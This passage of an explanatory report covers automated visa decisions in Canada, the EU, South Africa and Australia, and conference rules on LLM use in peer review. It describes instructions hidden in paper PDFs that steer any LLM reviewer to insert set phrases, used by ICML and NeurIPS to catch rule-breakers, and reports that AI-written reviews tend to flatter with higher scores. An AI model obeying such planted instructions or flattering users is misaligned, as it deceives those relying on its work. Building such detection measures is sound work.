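The Court held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, concisely and in terms she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. For a visa rating, this might mean telling an applicant that one earlier trip abroad would have moved them from high risk to medium.

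The agency could not refuse simply by citing trade secrets. It had to give any information it believed was protected to the data protection authority or the court, which would weigh the competing interests. A consulate that feared applicants would game its software might have to do the same, although the GDPR lets states restrict the right by law for purposes such as public security.

This right applies to automated decisions as defined in Article 22, so it would generally not help someone whom an officer refused after reading an AI summary. Article 86 of the AI Act goes further, because it covers decisions that a deployer makes based on a high-risk system's output, even if a person makes the final decision. Applicants can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to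 their health, safety or fundamental rights. But under the Commission's draft guidelines, a neutral summariser is not high-risk. An applicant could therefore be refused a visa because a summary left something out and have no right to an explanation under either law.

For such an applicant, the summary would be more useful than an explanation of how the software works, because they could see within minutes that it left out the employer's letter. The office would have to keep the summary and disclose it with the refusal, removing anything sensitive. In *Mehrara*, the Canadian court questioned the deletion of Chinook's material and came close to recommending that the department keep it, but did not order it to do so.

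## Visas granted or refused without an officer

In the visa systems described so far, an officer makes any refusal, even if software shaped the decision. Some governments let software issue permission to travel on its own, and South Africa plans to let software refuse people too. These designs differ mainly in which decisions software can make without an officer.

| Design | What the software may do alone | What a person handles | Example |
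|---|---|---|---|
| Approve only | Approve all or part of an application | Everything the software does not approve | Canada |
| Approve or refer | Issue permission if its checks find nothing | Cases in which a check finds a match | The EU's ETIAS, not yet launched |
| Approve or refuse | Approve and refuse | Cases the software treats as anomalies | South Africa's planned system |

Neither of the first two designs lets software refuse anyone, but their defaults are opposite. In Canada, an officer assesses any application that the software does not approve, while ETIAS grants permission automatically unless its checks raise a concern.

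### Canada's ban on automated refusals

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada has extended automatic eligibility approvals beyond visitor visas: in 2021 to spouses and partners applying from inside Canada, in 2022 to some people asking to extend a visit, and in 2024 to spouses and partners abroad.

The Ontario Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence in Immigration Practice* says some positive decisions are generated without an officer's review. It may be counting eligibility findings as decisions, since an officer still decides admissibility.

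The ban on automated refusals is the department's own policy. The department says section 186.1 of the Immigration and Refugee Protection Act permits automated systems to make "a decision or determination", a phrase that seems to include refusals. The Canadian Bar Association points out that Parliament has not amended the Act to govern AI. A future government could therefore probably drop the ban without new legislation, at least for tools rated below Level III under the federal directive on automated decisions.

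The reason for the ban is that wrong approvals and wrong refusals harm different people. If software wrongly approves a tourist, a border officer may still notice the problem, and if the tourist overstays, the harm is spread across the public. If it wrongly refuses someone, the applicant and their family bear all of the harm. Refused applicants also need reasons and a way to contest them.

This reasoning is weaker in a capped programme, where each person the software approves takes a place that someone else wanted. A wrong approval can therefore harm another applicant. A correct approval can also do so if it moves one qualified person ahead of another because the first person's file was easier for the software to read.

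The usual objection is that people whom the software does not approve may face delay and closer scrutiny, as with triage. But the results can be unequal even if officers examine every file in the same way. Suppose two groups are equally well qualified, but the software approves 70% of one and 30% of the other, and officers wrongly refuse 10% of the files they see. Officers will then refuse 3% of the first group and 7% of the second, although the software refused nobody. Tian, McFarland and Guo (2025), in *Automated decision making and deportation*, argue more generally that software which gathers and filters information for an official can influence a decision as surely as software that reasons about it.

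The department can reply that people outside the quick lane would have waited anyway, and that automatic approvals free officers to work on their files. That is a good reply if officers actually spend the saved time on those files. But IRCC is also reducing its staff, which it says is unrelated to its AI tools. Whatever the reason for the cuts, they probably leave less of the saved time for the harder cases.

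### ETIAS and the referral of matches

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will check visitors who don't need a visa, such as Americans and Britons, before they travel to 30 European countries. An authorisation will cost €20 and generally last three years or until the passport expires, according to *EU again pushes back ETIAS travel authorization scheme, with launch date uncertain* (Donmez, 2026).

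Under Article 20 of *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240* (2018), a central system checks each application for a "hit", a match between the applicant's details and, for example, a record in a security or migration database. If there is no hit, Article 21, *Results of the automated processing*, requires the system to issue the travel authorisation automatically. Because EU law authorises this automated decision, it falls under one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR.

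After a hit, Article 22 of the ETIAS regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240*, requires staff to check whether the applicant's data match the data that triggered it. This should clear someone who merely shares a name with a wanted person. If the match is real, the application goes to the ETIAS national unit of one member state, where staff process it manually under Article 26. Article 25 determines which state is responsible. If a single state supplied the data behind the hit, the application goes to that state, which makes sense because it is best placed to know what the record means.

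The screening rules in Article 33 of the same regulation are harder to supervise. They compare applicants with indicators of security, illegal immigration or epidemic risk, which is a form of profiling. A person can check whether a passport number matches a stolen passport, but can't check a resemblance to a risky group in the same way, so the national unit has to judge the individual. Article 26 forbids the unit to decide automatically on the basis of a match with these indicators. Article 37 gives refused applicants the right to appeal in the member state that refused them.

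Even a hit that staff later dismiss delays the traveller, possibly long enough to miss a funeral. Afar's *Travelers Get a Reprieve as Europe Pushes Back Its ETIAS Entry Requirement* reports official estimates that most applications should take minutes and some up to four days, but that a request for more documents can extend this to 14 days and an interview to 30.

ETIAS has not started operating, so there are no figures on how many travellers get a hit, or on how often national units decide that a hit is no reason to refuse. The EU originally planned to start it in 2021. In July 2026 eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's large border databases, acknowledged that a launch by the end of the year was no longer feasible, and Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported a further official delay in August. Corry's *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam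 sites* (2026) reported that there was still no confirmed date in mid-October. It attributed the delay to problems with the Entry/Exit System, which records border crossings and which ETIAS depends on.

### South Africa's Electronic Travel Authorisation

Unlike ETIAS, South Africa's Electronic Travel Authorisation (ETA) serves people who need a visa. It started as a pilot in October 2025 for travellers from China, India, Indonesia and Mexico, and the president officially launched it on 12 August 2026.

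South Africa's home affairs minister described the process at the launch (Schreiber 2026, *Launch of South Africa's Electronic Travel Authorisation*). The traveller registers online, scans a passport and uploads a selfie. Software compares the selfie with the passport photo and checks more than 40 features of the passport. After the traveller pays, an automated risk analysis checks for signs of fraud. Approved applicants receive their authorisation within 24 hours, and a camera at the border confirms that the right person has arrived.

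A person steps in when the system detects an anomaly that needs further adjudication, a spokesperson for the minister told ITWeb. Otherwise, the department plans to have machine learning make yes-or-no decisions. Software could therefore refuse applicants, whereas ETIAS sends every possible refusal to a national unit. How much the two systems differ depends on what counts as an anomaly. If a person must examine every sign of fraud, the South African system works much like ETIAS, but if a suspicious passport leads straight to a rejection, software is refusing people by itself. The department has not explained which happens.

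The published numbers also don't show whether people or software made the refusals. The department says that the system processes 85% of applications automatically. Tourism Update's *A first look at South Africa’s ETA platform* reports that this figure was already in the website's list of common questions when the pilot opened, so it probably began as an estimate. Schreiber said at the launch that the ETA had processed 216,204 applications and rejected 6,126 fraudulent ones, or about 2.8%. If 15% of those applications went to a person, that would be about 32,000 files, so people could have made all the refusals, but software could also have made nearly all of them.

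The totals are also inconsistent. Two weeks before the launch, the minister cited more than 5,500 refusals and more than 85,000 travellers "successfully processed", according to the Sunday Times' *Home affairs to expand digital visa system after blocking 5,500 travellers* (2026), which implies a refusal rate of about 6%. The two totals probably count different things, perhaps approved travellers in one case and all applications in the other.

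Schreiber presents the rejections as proof that the system catches fraud, but they show only how many applications it turned away. If the checks rejected one honest applicant in 200, roughly 1,000 of the 6,126 rejected applicants would be honest. Estimating the true number would require someone to re-examine a sample of the rejections by hand.

It isn't clear whether the risk analysis uses machine learning or only fixed rules. The department's website calls the assessment "AI-powered", but at the launch Schreiber spoke only of "automated risk analysis" and described machine learning for all visa categories as an aim. Fixed rules could handle some of the checks, such as comparing applicants with criminal databases and spotting reused documents. When a fixed rule leads to a refusal, there is a definite reason that the applicant can try to rebut, such as a document that someone else had already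 used. A machine-learning score may combine dozens of weak signals, and an honest applicant may have no idea which of them to address.

The minister's main argument for removing officers is that it prevents corruption. "Corruption is not only being fought; it is being replaced by automation," Schreiber said, according to ITWeb. An official who does not decide an application cannot sell the decision. Automation would also be faster for honest applicants, and ITWeb reports that the ETA is replacing a backlog of more than 306,000 paper applications. Applicants in China and India previously had to travel to one of a few offices, leave their passports there and wait for weeks.

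The argument works well for routine approvals, where an official might demand a bribe just to do the job. It is less convincing for applicants with forged documents or a bad record, who are the most willing to pay. The system should flag these applicants and send at least some of them to an official, who could then sell them approval. Anyone who can change the rules or edit the records would have even more influence, because one change could affect thousands of applications. Automation could still reduce corruption overall, since a few officials are easier to watch than many, but the department would need to log and audit what they do.

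The government plans to add study and work visas in early 2027, and Schreiber has also mentioned spousal visas. These require much more judgement than tourist visas. A selfie and a passport scan can establish who someone is, but they can't show whether a mid-career accountant has a good reason to study data science or whether a marriage is genuine. To refuse such applicants, the software would have to predict what they will do or judge their explanations, and the pilot's record with tourists is little evidence of how well it can do either.

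Little is known about how ETA applicants can contest a refusal. The site automatically notifies applicants of a rejection, but neither Schreiber's speech nor ITWeb's account of the planned system mentions an appeal. South African immigration law generally allows people to seek review of adverse decisions. The department also says the ETA follows a data protection law that, much like the GDPR, restricts decisions based solely on automated profiling. An applicant abroad would still need to know that these protections exist and whether software or a person made the decision.

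### Australia's computers as the minister

Australia authorised automated visa decisions in 2001, when Parliament added section 495A to the Migration Act, according to LSJ's *Computer says no*. Under the current text (Federal Register of Legislation, 2026), the minister may arrange for computer programs to make decisions under the main visa provisions, and the law treats each result as the minister's own decision. The section does not distinguish between granting and refusing a visa. Such a section is necessary because a system that itself makes an administrative decision under legislation needs express legislative authority, according to guidance from Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the government's bills.

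The Department of Home Affairs says it uses the power only in applicants' favour. It told The Koala News that computers help to grant visas, including student visas, but that an officer makes every refusal (*Home Affairs confirms computer assisted processing used in student visa system*). Australia therefore resembles Canada in having an approve-only policy under a law that permits more. The department also uses "risk settings" to decide how closely to examine particular groups of applicants, but has not disclosed the criteria.

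Section 495B of the Act provides a remedy for computer error. The minister may replace a computer's decision with one more favourable to the applicant if the same provision would have allowed the new decision and an official certificate states that the program was not functioning correctly. But the minister has no duty to consider doing this, even if the applicant asks.

The certificate is a bigger obstacle than it looks, because a program can function correctly and still produce a wrong decision from wrong information. This seems to have happened to a man whom the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) calls Mr D. He held a bridging visa, which let him stay and work while his asylum claim was decided. One division of the appeals tribunal overturned the refusal of his claim and sent it back to the department. Another division then found that it had no jurisdiction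 over him, because the first had already dealt with his case. The department recorded the second finding without the reason. In October 2023 its system treated the entry as meaning that he had never made a valid appeal, and automatically cancelled his bridging visa.

The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, found the cancellation unlawful. Mr D's employer suspended him, and his family lost its only income for over two months. He sent the department the tribunal's decision, but the department rejected two new applications and told him it could not review a decision it had already made. His third application succeeded. If the program applied its rule properly to an incomplete record, nobody could have certified that it was malfunctioning, so section 495B would not have helped him.

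The case also shows a gap in the department's assurance about refusals. Even if software never refuses an application, in this case it took away a visa that someone already had, which can be worse. The people who handled Mr D's complaints also failed as a safeguard for two months, although they had the document that proved him right. The department accepted all six of the Ombudsman's recommendations, including a review of its safeguards for automated decisions.

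A parliamentary committee had earlier raised a different concern, about plans to automate discretionary migration decisions. It warned that a program that applies set criteria inflexibly may prevent the case-by-case judgement the law expects, according to iTnews' *Gov asked to explain automated decision plans in migration, biosecurity*. On this view, a program can safely check whether an applicant holds a valid passport, but it cannot safely decide whether to make an exception for compelling reasons, because nobody can list all such reasons in advance.

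In July 2026 the government asked the attorney-general to develop a broader framework for automated decisions across federal agencies, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a competing bill in September in response to Robodebt, an automated scheme that unlawfully demanded repayments from welfare recipients. The bill would require agencies to tell people when automation had determined an outcome and would let humans override it, according to Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026). An override that didn't require proof of a malfunction would have suited Mr D's case much better than section 495B. The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is preparing its own safeguards.

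Applicants refused by an officer are also losing some of their access to oral hearings. A 2026 act requires the Administrative Review Tribunal to review certain temporary visa refusals without one, according to the tribunal's *Upcoming changes affecting temporary visa refusal reviews* (2026). The government intends to start with student visas, a category in which software already grants some applications and helps determine how closely officers examine the others.

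## Rules against delegating a peer reviewer's judgement

The EU's AI Act does not cover the peer review of papers, so conferences and journals write their own rules about how reviewers may use AI. Most recent rules let reviewers use an LLM for some of the work but forbid them to delegate their judgement of the paper to it.

### Where help turns into delegation

An LLM can help with every part of a review, from understanding the paper and checking its references to writing and polishing the report, scoring the paper and recommending a decision. A reviewer delegates judgement when the LLM supplies the reasons for or against the paper, or determines how much they matter. Suppose a paper proposes a faster way to train image classifiers. A reviewer who asks an LLM to explain an unfamiliar statistical test is still the one assessing the paper, but asking it whether the comparison with older methods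 is fair hands over part of the assessment.

Under Policy B, the permissive option for ICML's 2026 conference, reviewers may ask an LLM clarifying questions, use it to find related work and have it polish their finished review. They may not ask it to identify strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions for the authors, outline the review or write it. In ICML's example workflow, the reviewer reads the paper with the LLM's help and then, without it, writes down a summary, the strengths and weaknesses, and an overall judgement with three reasons. The reviewer returns to the LLM only for polishing.

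Policy B also forbids reviewers to ask for a summary. This is stricter than the European Commission's draft guidelines on visas, which exempt a neutral summary of an applicant's interview from the high-risk category. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) explain in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* that many reviewers wanted summaries, but allowing them would conflict with the goal of keeping human assessment central. A reviewer who starts from a summary sees what the LLM selected, much like a visa officer whose screen leaves out the employer's letter.

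Some of the permitted tasks also come close to judgement. ICML lets an LLM look for overlaps with earlier work, which largely determine how original a paper is. Polishing a review can turn a tentative doubt into a firm objection, and ICML warns reviewers to watch for embellishments and invented content. A reviewer can therefore obey Policy B and still get an important criticism from the LLM.

### The current rules

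Other venues have different rules. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* for its 2027 conference lets reviewers generate text with an LLM if they also file an assessment they wrote themselves. STOC lets reviewers use LLMs with the authors' consent. The publisher Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* prohibits entering manuscripts into AI tools. *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews* (Sansing, 2026) sets out the rules of PREreview, a site where researchers publicly review preprints (papers posted before formal publication).

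| Venue | Date of the rule | May an LLM read the paper? | What may it do for the reviewer? | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML, Policy A | December 2025, for the 2026 conference | No | Nothing | Not needed |
| ICML, Policy B | December 2025, for the 2026 conference | Yes, if the tool protects privacy | Explain, find related work, polish | No requirement |
| NeurIPS, main track | 2026 handbook | Only the conference's own LLM, on designated papers | Assist on those papers, nothing on others | The system logs its use |
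| ICLR | For the 2027 conference | Not specified | Generate or edit text | Yes, with the reviewer's original assessment and the LLM exchange |
| STOC | For the 2027 conference | Yes, with the authors' consent | Support the reviewer's judgement, not replace it | Yes, in every review |
| Elsevier journals | June 2026 | No, not even a private tool | Polish the report, search background literature | Yes, except for basic spelling and grammar checks |
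| PREreview | 29 October 2026 | Not to produce a whole review | Suggest ideas or structure, polish | Yes, except for occasional polishing |

ICML made two policies on using LLMs in peer review because its reviewers and authors disagreed. In November 2025 the organisers asked 500 past reviewers which they preferred, and 74 replied. As reviewers, about 40% strongly preferred a ban and 30% strongly preferred to use LLMs. As authors, about half would require a ban. The conference therefore let authors demand Policy A, the ban, for their paper if any of them who reviewed for ICML were willing to follow it too. It also planned to randomise some assignments to check whether reviewers under the two policies gave systematically different scores.

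NeurIPS describes an experiment that randomly assigns each consenting reviewer's papers to no AI help, open-ended help or more structured help. Area chairs then rate the reviews without knowing which kind of help, if any, the reviewer had. A separate NeurIPS track, for evaluations and datasets, bans all use of LLMs in reviewing.

ICLR's requirement is the most interesting for human oversight in general. Reviewers must first write an assessment without AI, and ICLR treats a substantial mismatch between it and the final review as misrepresentation. Senior chairs can read the first assessment, but the paper's authors can't. Canada's directive on automated decisions does not require visa officers to write a first assessment like this. ICLR's rule depends partly on honesty, because a determined reviewer could ask an LLM for the first assessment and paraphrase it. But the reviewer would have to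 do this deliberately, and chairs would still have a document to compare with the review.

PREreview relies more on labelling AI use than on prohibiting it. It tells reviewers never to give an AI model a whole preprint and publish the review it produces. Using AI does not necessarily break its code of conduct, but failing to declare its use does. PREreview labels reviews with declared AI use "AI-supported review" and does not add them to the reviewer's ORCID record, a public list of a researcher's work.

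### Confidentiality, accountability and judgement

Venues give three main reasons for these rules. One way to test these reasons is to imagine a conference with its own secure LLM, which doesn't store or share any data, and reviewers who always disclose using it.

A secure LLM would remove most of the confidentiality argument against delegating reviews. Authors submit unpublished work expecting only the people handling it to see it. Elsevier argues that uploading a manuscript to an AI tool may violate the authors' confidentiality and proprietary rights, even if the tool is private, because the paper still goes to a third party. *Guidelines for Use of Generative AI Tools*, from the computer architecture conference ISCA, adds that reviewers must destroy their copies of papers, which is hard to enforce once an AI tool has received one.

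These are reasons to control which tools reviewers use. The NeurIPS experiment runs inside OpenReview, the site that already holds the papers. Elsevier gives its editors private AI tools within its own systems. Its head of generative AI policy told Panda (2026), in *Using AI in peer review with confidence*, that it is working on AI support for reviewers there too. STOC, by contrast, says it is making all submissions public partly so that reviewers can use LLMs without breaching confidentiality.

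A secure system cannot settle the question of consent. Some authors don't want an LLM to read their paper however safe the system is, and STOC asks for authors' agreement even though the papers are public.

Strict confidentiality rules also restrict reviewers more than they first appear to. Elsevier's earlier wording, which Unsoed's *Generative AI Policies* still reproduces for an Indonesian journal, barred reviewers from using AI even to improve the language of their reports. The 2026 version allows this if the report contains nothing confidential from the manuscript. But a useful report is full of confidential details, such as the second experiment's lack of a control group. A reviewer who follows the rule closely can use AI to polish little beyond general comments.

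The argument from accountability is stronger in the imagined conference, but it doesn't justify a ban. ICML, ICLR and Elsevier all hold reviewers responsible for everything in their reviews, so a reviewer who submits an invented reference can't blame the LLM. People can take responsibility for text they did not write, as senior researchers do when a student drafts a joint paper. Accountability requires the reviewer to check the text well enough to defend it. The quantum information conference QIP, in its *Policy for AI in Reviewing*, tells reviewers to verify any AI analysis they rely on and to take part in the committee's discussion themselves.

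Disclosure helps chairs hold reviewers to account, but it also has a drawback. PREreview exempts light polishing from disclosure because a declaration might prejudice readers against people reviewing in a second language. A reviewer can also meet a disclosure requirement by ticking the box and submitting an AI review unread, much as a visa officer can sign a refusal without opening the file.

Judgement is the only one of the three grounds that still supports a ban on delegation in the imagined conference, and it contains two different arguments. One, made by Elsevier, is that AI tools may reach incorrect, incomplete or biased conclusions. The strength of this argument depends on how good the tools are. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid human experts and found the AI reviews better on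 every measure they constructed. If this holds widely, the risk of error is a reason to choose tools carefully and check their work, and human reviews will need the same checks.

Mel Andrews takes a harder position in a talk that the computer scientist Ben Recht describes in argmin's *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*. Andrews argues that LLM-generated text is only ever accidentally connected to the truth, so an LLM cannot do the part of peer review that requires thinking. Recht does not fully endorse this. Andrews's claim is difficult to reconcile with King and Worthington's results, unless the accidental connection is remarkably regular.

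The other argument from judgement is that a conference wants independent opinions from its reviewers. ICML asks for three reviews of each paper to get three opinions. If all three reviewers ask the same LLM what is wrong with the paper, the area chair may receive one opinion in three wordings and mistake the agreement for confirmation. This would be true even if the LLM were a better critic than any of the reviewers. Secrecy makes the problem worse, but even with disclosure the area chair lacks independent opinions.

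A widely used LLM is also a target for manipulation. NeurIPS bans hidden instructions to AI reviewers but warns of a grey zone in which authors adjust their wording to please an LLM. Reviewers who rely on an LLM could then penalise authors who wrote for human readers.

### How many reviewers use LLMs anyway

In November 2025 Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, suspected that AI had written a review of one of Neubig's papers, and offered a reward to anyone who would analyse all the reviews at ICLR 2026. Pangram Labs, which makes software for detecting AI text, checked 75,800 reviews of 19,490 papers. It classified 21% of the reviews, about 15,900, as fully AI-generated, according to *Скандал в света на ИИ*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa about a report in *Nature*. Bradley Emi of Pangram said that the AI-generated reviews tended to give higher scores,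 probably because LLMs tend to flatter their users.

The detector analyses the wording of a review, which doesn't show how the reviewer produced it. A review by someone who read the paper closely and asked an LLM to turn two pages of notes into prose may look the same as one by someone who uploaded the PDF and pasted the output. The detector can also mistake human writing for AI writing, but these errors alone probably don't explain the result. Even if it wrongly flagged 5% of all the reviews, that would account for fewer than 3,800 of the 15,900.

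The 21% also doesn't measure rule-breaking, because ICLR allowed reviewers to use LLMs in 2026 if they disclosed it, kept the paper confidential and took responsibility for the content. An openly AI-written review could have followed the rules, and Pangram's figure doesn't separate disclosed cases from undisclosed ones. ICLR used detectors only to pick out suspicious papers and reviews, and relied on area chairs to find concrete faults in them, such as false claims or invented references.

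Survey estimates of how many reviewers use AI vary widely. The publisher Frontiers reports 53% in *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace* (2025), based on a survey of 1,645 researchers. Most of them used it for drafting, clarity or summaries. According to News Ghana, about 19% used it to evaluate methods, statistics or experimental design, the use closest to delegating judgement.

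Research Information's *Navigating the future of peer review in the age of generative AI* reports that 32% of respondents to an IOP Publishing survey of physical scientists had used generative AI in reviewing, most of them only for grammar or flow. About 13% had used it to digest or summarise the paper, and 2% to write a full review. IOP Publishing's *AI and Peer Review 2025* (2025) reports that 348 of the 30,570 researchers contacted replied, so 2% is about seven reviewers. Researchers who did not reply may use AI more or less than those who did, and some who replied may not have admitted to breaking a journal's rules.

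In the same survey, 57% of researchers said they would be unhappy if AI wrote a review of their own manuscript, and 42% if AI only augmented it. These answers may not conflict much with reviewers' use of AI, although Research Information sees a contradiction. Most respondents who used AI did so to tidy their prose, and a person can consistently do that and still object to a review that a machine wrote from scratch.

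A complete ban would also drive away reviewers. In ICML's surveys, about 70% of respondents said they were likely to use an LLM for polishing. About 40% said that without an LLM to help with writing, they would be hampered and might stop reviewing.

### ICML's marked papers

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML's organisers checked whether reviewers under Policy A obeyed the ban, which they had all either chosen or said they would accept. The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and randomly picked two for each paper. They then hid an instruction in the paper's PDF, invisible to a human reader, that told any LLM to include both phrases in its review. If a reviewer gave the PDF to an LLM and pasted the answer into the review form, the review would usually contain both phrases.

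The chance of drawing any particular pair was below one in ten billion, so a person would almost never write both by coincidence. The organisers calculated a probability of 0.0001 that they had wrongly flagged even one review under Policy A. They did not use general AI-text detectors. A person also inspected every flagged review, partly to check that the reviewer wasn't just reporting the hidden text.

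ICML flagged and deleted 795 reviews, about 1% of its total, written by 506 people. Of these people, 51 had more than half of their reviews flagged, and ICML removed them from the reviewer pool and deleted the rest of their reviews.

ICML then rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. Each paper must nominate one of its authors as a "reciprocal reviewer", who reviews other people's work in return, and ICML rejected a paper if its reciprocal reviewer had written a flagged review. The rejections involved 398 reciprocal reviewers. The other 108 flagged reviewers were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission, so their reviews led to no rejections. The organisers' post originally described all 506 as reciprocal reviewers who had co-authored the rejected papers, an error they corrected on 26 March 2026. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* could also mislead readers,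 since the penalty was for using AI to review other people's papers, not to write the rejected ones.

The 1% is a minimum. The hidden instructions didn't always work, although most of the LLMs that the organisers tried before the deadline followed them over 80% of the time. Reviewers could also remove the instructions or rewrite the result, and the trick was public for nearly the whole review period. The 1% is a share of all reviews, including those under Policy B, so the rate among reviewers who had promised to avoid LLMs must be higher. The 1% can't be compared directly with Pangram's 21%, which comes from another conference with a different rule and from a method that looks at the whole text.

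ICML's trap enforced the ban on using LLMs but not the ban on delegating judgement. The organisers took action only under Policy A. A reviewer under Policy B who had an LLM write the entire review also broke the rules, but the hidden phrases could not have proved it. Policy B lets reviewers upload the paper and have an LLM polish their own text, and the LLM might insert the phrases while doing so. Agarwal and colleagues had acknowledged before the conference that some parts of Policy B were not realistically enforceable. They planned to rely on trust, reports of violations and obvious signs such as invented content.

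The penalty was also blunt. The organisers said they were not judging the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions, so a reviewer who read a paper thoroughly and then had an LLM tidy up the review could lose their own paper, just like one who never opened the file. Their co-authors lost it too. In the organisers' favour, the reviewers had explicitly agreed to the rule, nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had to follow Policy A, and a conference has few other ways to discipline volunteers.

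### Objections to the traps

NeurIPS later hid instructions in its own papers, and some reviewers found them. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports the objections. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, argued that a trap that presumes bad faith "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on". Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair, replied that ICML's approach had received "overwhelming support" from researchers who were tired of colleagues pasting in AI reviews without effort. Agarwal and colleagues argue that a conference protects trust by acting against people who break rules they agreed to.

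That reply works better for ICML than for NeurIPS. ICML's reviewers could choose, and the trap enforced their choice. NeurIPS banned LLMs on every paper outside its experiment, so it may have caught people who never accepted the ban as reasonable but had to agree to it to review.

Auer also found that the hidden text could lead reviewers to punish innocent authors. He sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents, which can make hidden text visible. When he saw the instructions in the first of his eight papers, he assumed the authors had planted them to manipulate AI reviewers, which NeurIPS forbids, and initially rejected the paper. He withdrew the flag after finding the same instructions in a second paper, but other reviewers may not have realised that the authors weren't responsible. The NeurIPS committee says it has told reviewers who noticed the text not to penalise individual papers, but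 it can't reach those who said nothing. It declined to discuss the method in detail because doing so would make the method less effective.

The NeurIPS phrases included "The claims of the paper", which many human reviewers would write unprompted. Sara Atito of the University of Surrey found the same instruction in all four papers she reviewed and in her own submission. If the phrases were that common and the same in every paper, a match would be much weaker evidence than at ICML, and a person checking flagged reviews would have to rely on other signs of AI use.

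Recht considers it absurd to reject papers under a policy based on a survey with 74 respondents, and predicts that reviewers will look for the watermark next time. He also thinks that conference review is already so mechanical that LLMs suit it well, and that each new rule makes it more mechanical. His prediction is plausible, since ICML's organisers concede that their method is easy to get around. His complaint about the survey is less convincing. Both policies were offered because the survey found disagreement, and the penalty applied only to people who had accepted the stricter one.

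Atito adds that organisers blame reviewers because they are "the visible point of failure" in a system with larger problems. One of those problems is the volume of submissions, which STOC reports rose at ICLR from 20,000 for 2026 to 60,000 for 2027. At the 2026 rate of roughly four reviews per paper, ICLR will need more than 230,000 reviews, and a reviewer with too many papers will be tempted to delegate regardless of the policy.

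## AI reviews as an additional opinion on a paper

Conference organizers who worry about reviewers secretly using LLMs can also commission AI reviews themselves, label them and put them beside the human ones. These reviews offer a second opinion and do not decide whether a paper is accepted. The largest trial so far took place at AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which reviewed its papers between August and November 2025.

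Biswas and colleagues report that AAAI-26 received more than 30,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before, and needed over 28,000 committee members. Each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review received one labelled AI review in addition to at least two human reviews. The AI review contained no score or recommendation and did not replace any human reviewer.

### How the system wrote a review

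LLMs tend to write poor reviews when simply asked to review a paper, so the organisers split the job into stages. Software first converted each PDF into text that preserved the equations and tables. An OpenAI reasoning model then examined the paper in five passes, looking for problems with its story (what it claims to solve, and how), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check the mathematics in the evaluation and correctness passes, and search for related work in the significance pass. It then compiled a review, checked the draft for unsupported claims and misreadings, and revised it.

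People were involved at two points. The organisers inspected the output for a first batch, 30% of the papers, before processing the rest. At the end, a person examined any output that an automated check had flagged for problems such as clues to the authors' identities. The run took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, or less than $23,000 in total, which OpenAI covered with donated credits.

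To test the system, the organisers had an LLM plant 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference. The system caught 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single request to review the paper. It did best on errors of correctness (76%) and worst on errors about a paper's significance (45%). The significance pass alone had caught 53% of the significance errors, so the final review left out some that had already been found. The test didn't count false alarms. It also didn't include human reviewers, so a 64% detection rate could be better or worse than a typical reviewer's.

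### What the participants thought

AAAI surveyed authors, reviewers and chairs and received 5,834 responses, each about one human or AI review. Respondents rated statements about the review from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). AI reviews scored better on average than human reviews on six of nine criteria. The table shows their five largest advantages and all three disadvantages.

| Criterion | Advantage of AI reviews |
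|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to the presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to the research design | +0.49 |
| Overall thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |
| Not containing technical errors | −0.22 |
| Not making wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |

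A difference of 0.67 is two-thirds of the distance between "neutral" and "agree". Respondents thought the AI reviews found more errors than human reviews but also made more, so someone has to check the AI reviews. Overall, 53.9% judged the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not.

About 47% of the reviewers and chairs who responded agreed that the AI review found concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, and about 49% agreed that it overlooked points a human would probably have caught. The most common complaint in the written comments was that the AI reviews judged novelty and significance poorly, which is consistent with the results of the planted-error test.

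Only 13.8% of these committee respondents said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper, while 55.6% said it had not. This could mean that reviewers kept their independence, or that they ignored the AI reviews. Still, if the 13.8% rate held for just one reviewer on every paper, the AI review would have changed a reviewer's evaluation of more than 3,000 papers.

The survey was voluntary, which limits what it can show. Authors sent only 575 responses about AI reviews, covering at most 2.5% of the papers, and area chairs sent 12. People with strong feelings about AI, for or against, were probably more likely to respond.

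The comparison with human reviews has two further problems. Only the human reviews had scores, so an author might have rated a human review lower out of resentment at a low score. But respondents rated the AI reviews more thorough for accepted papers as well as rejected ones, so resentment is unlikely to fully explain the difference. Respondents also knew which reviews came from AI, which may have lowered their ratings of those reviews. *AI-Augmented Peer Review, Collaboration Dynamics, and Human Reviewer Performance* (Livaudais and Iourovitski) reports a small 2024 trial in which people who knew AI might be involved gave reviews an average of 3.0 out of 5, compared with 3.7 from people who didn't.

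The biggest gap is the lack of a control group. Every paper received an AI review, so nobody can tell whether the AI reviews changed which papers AAAI accepted.

### Two randomised trials

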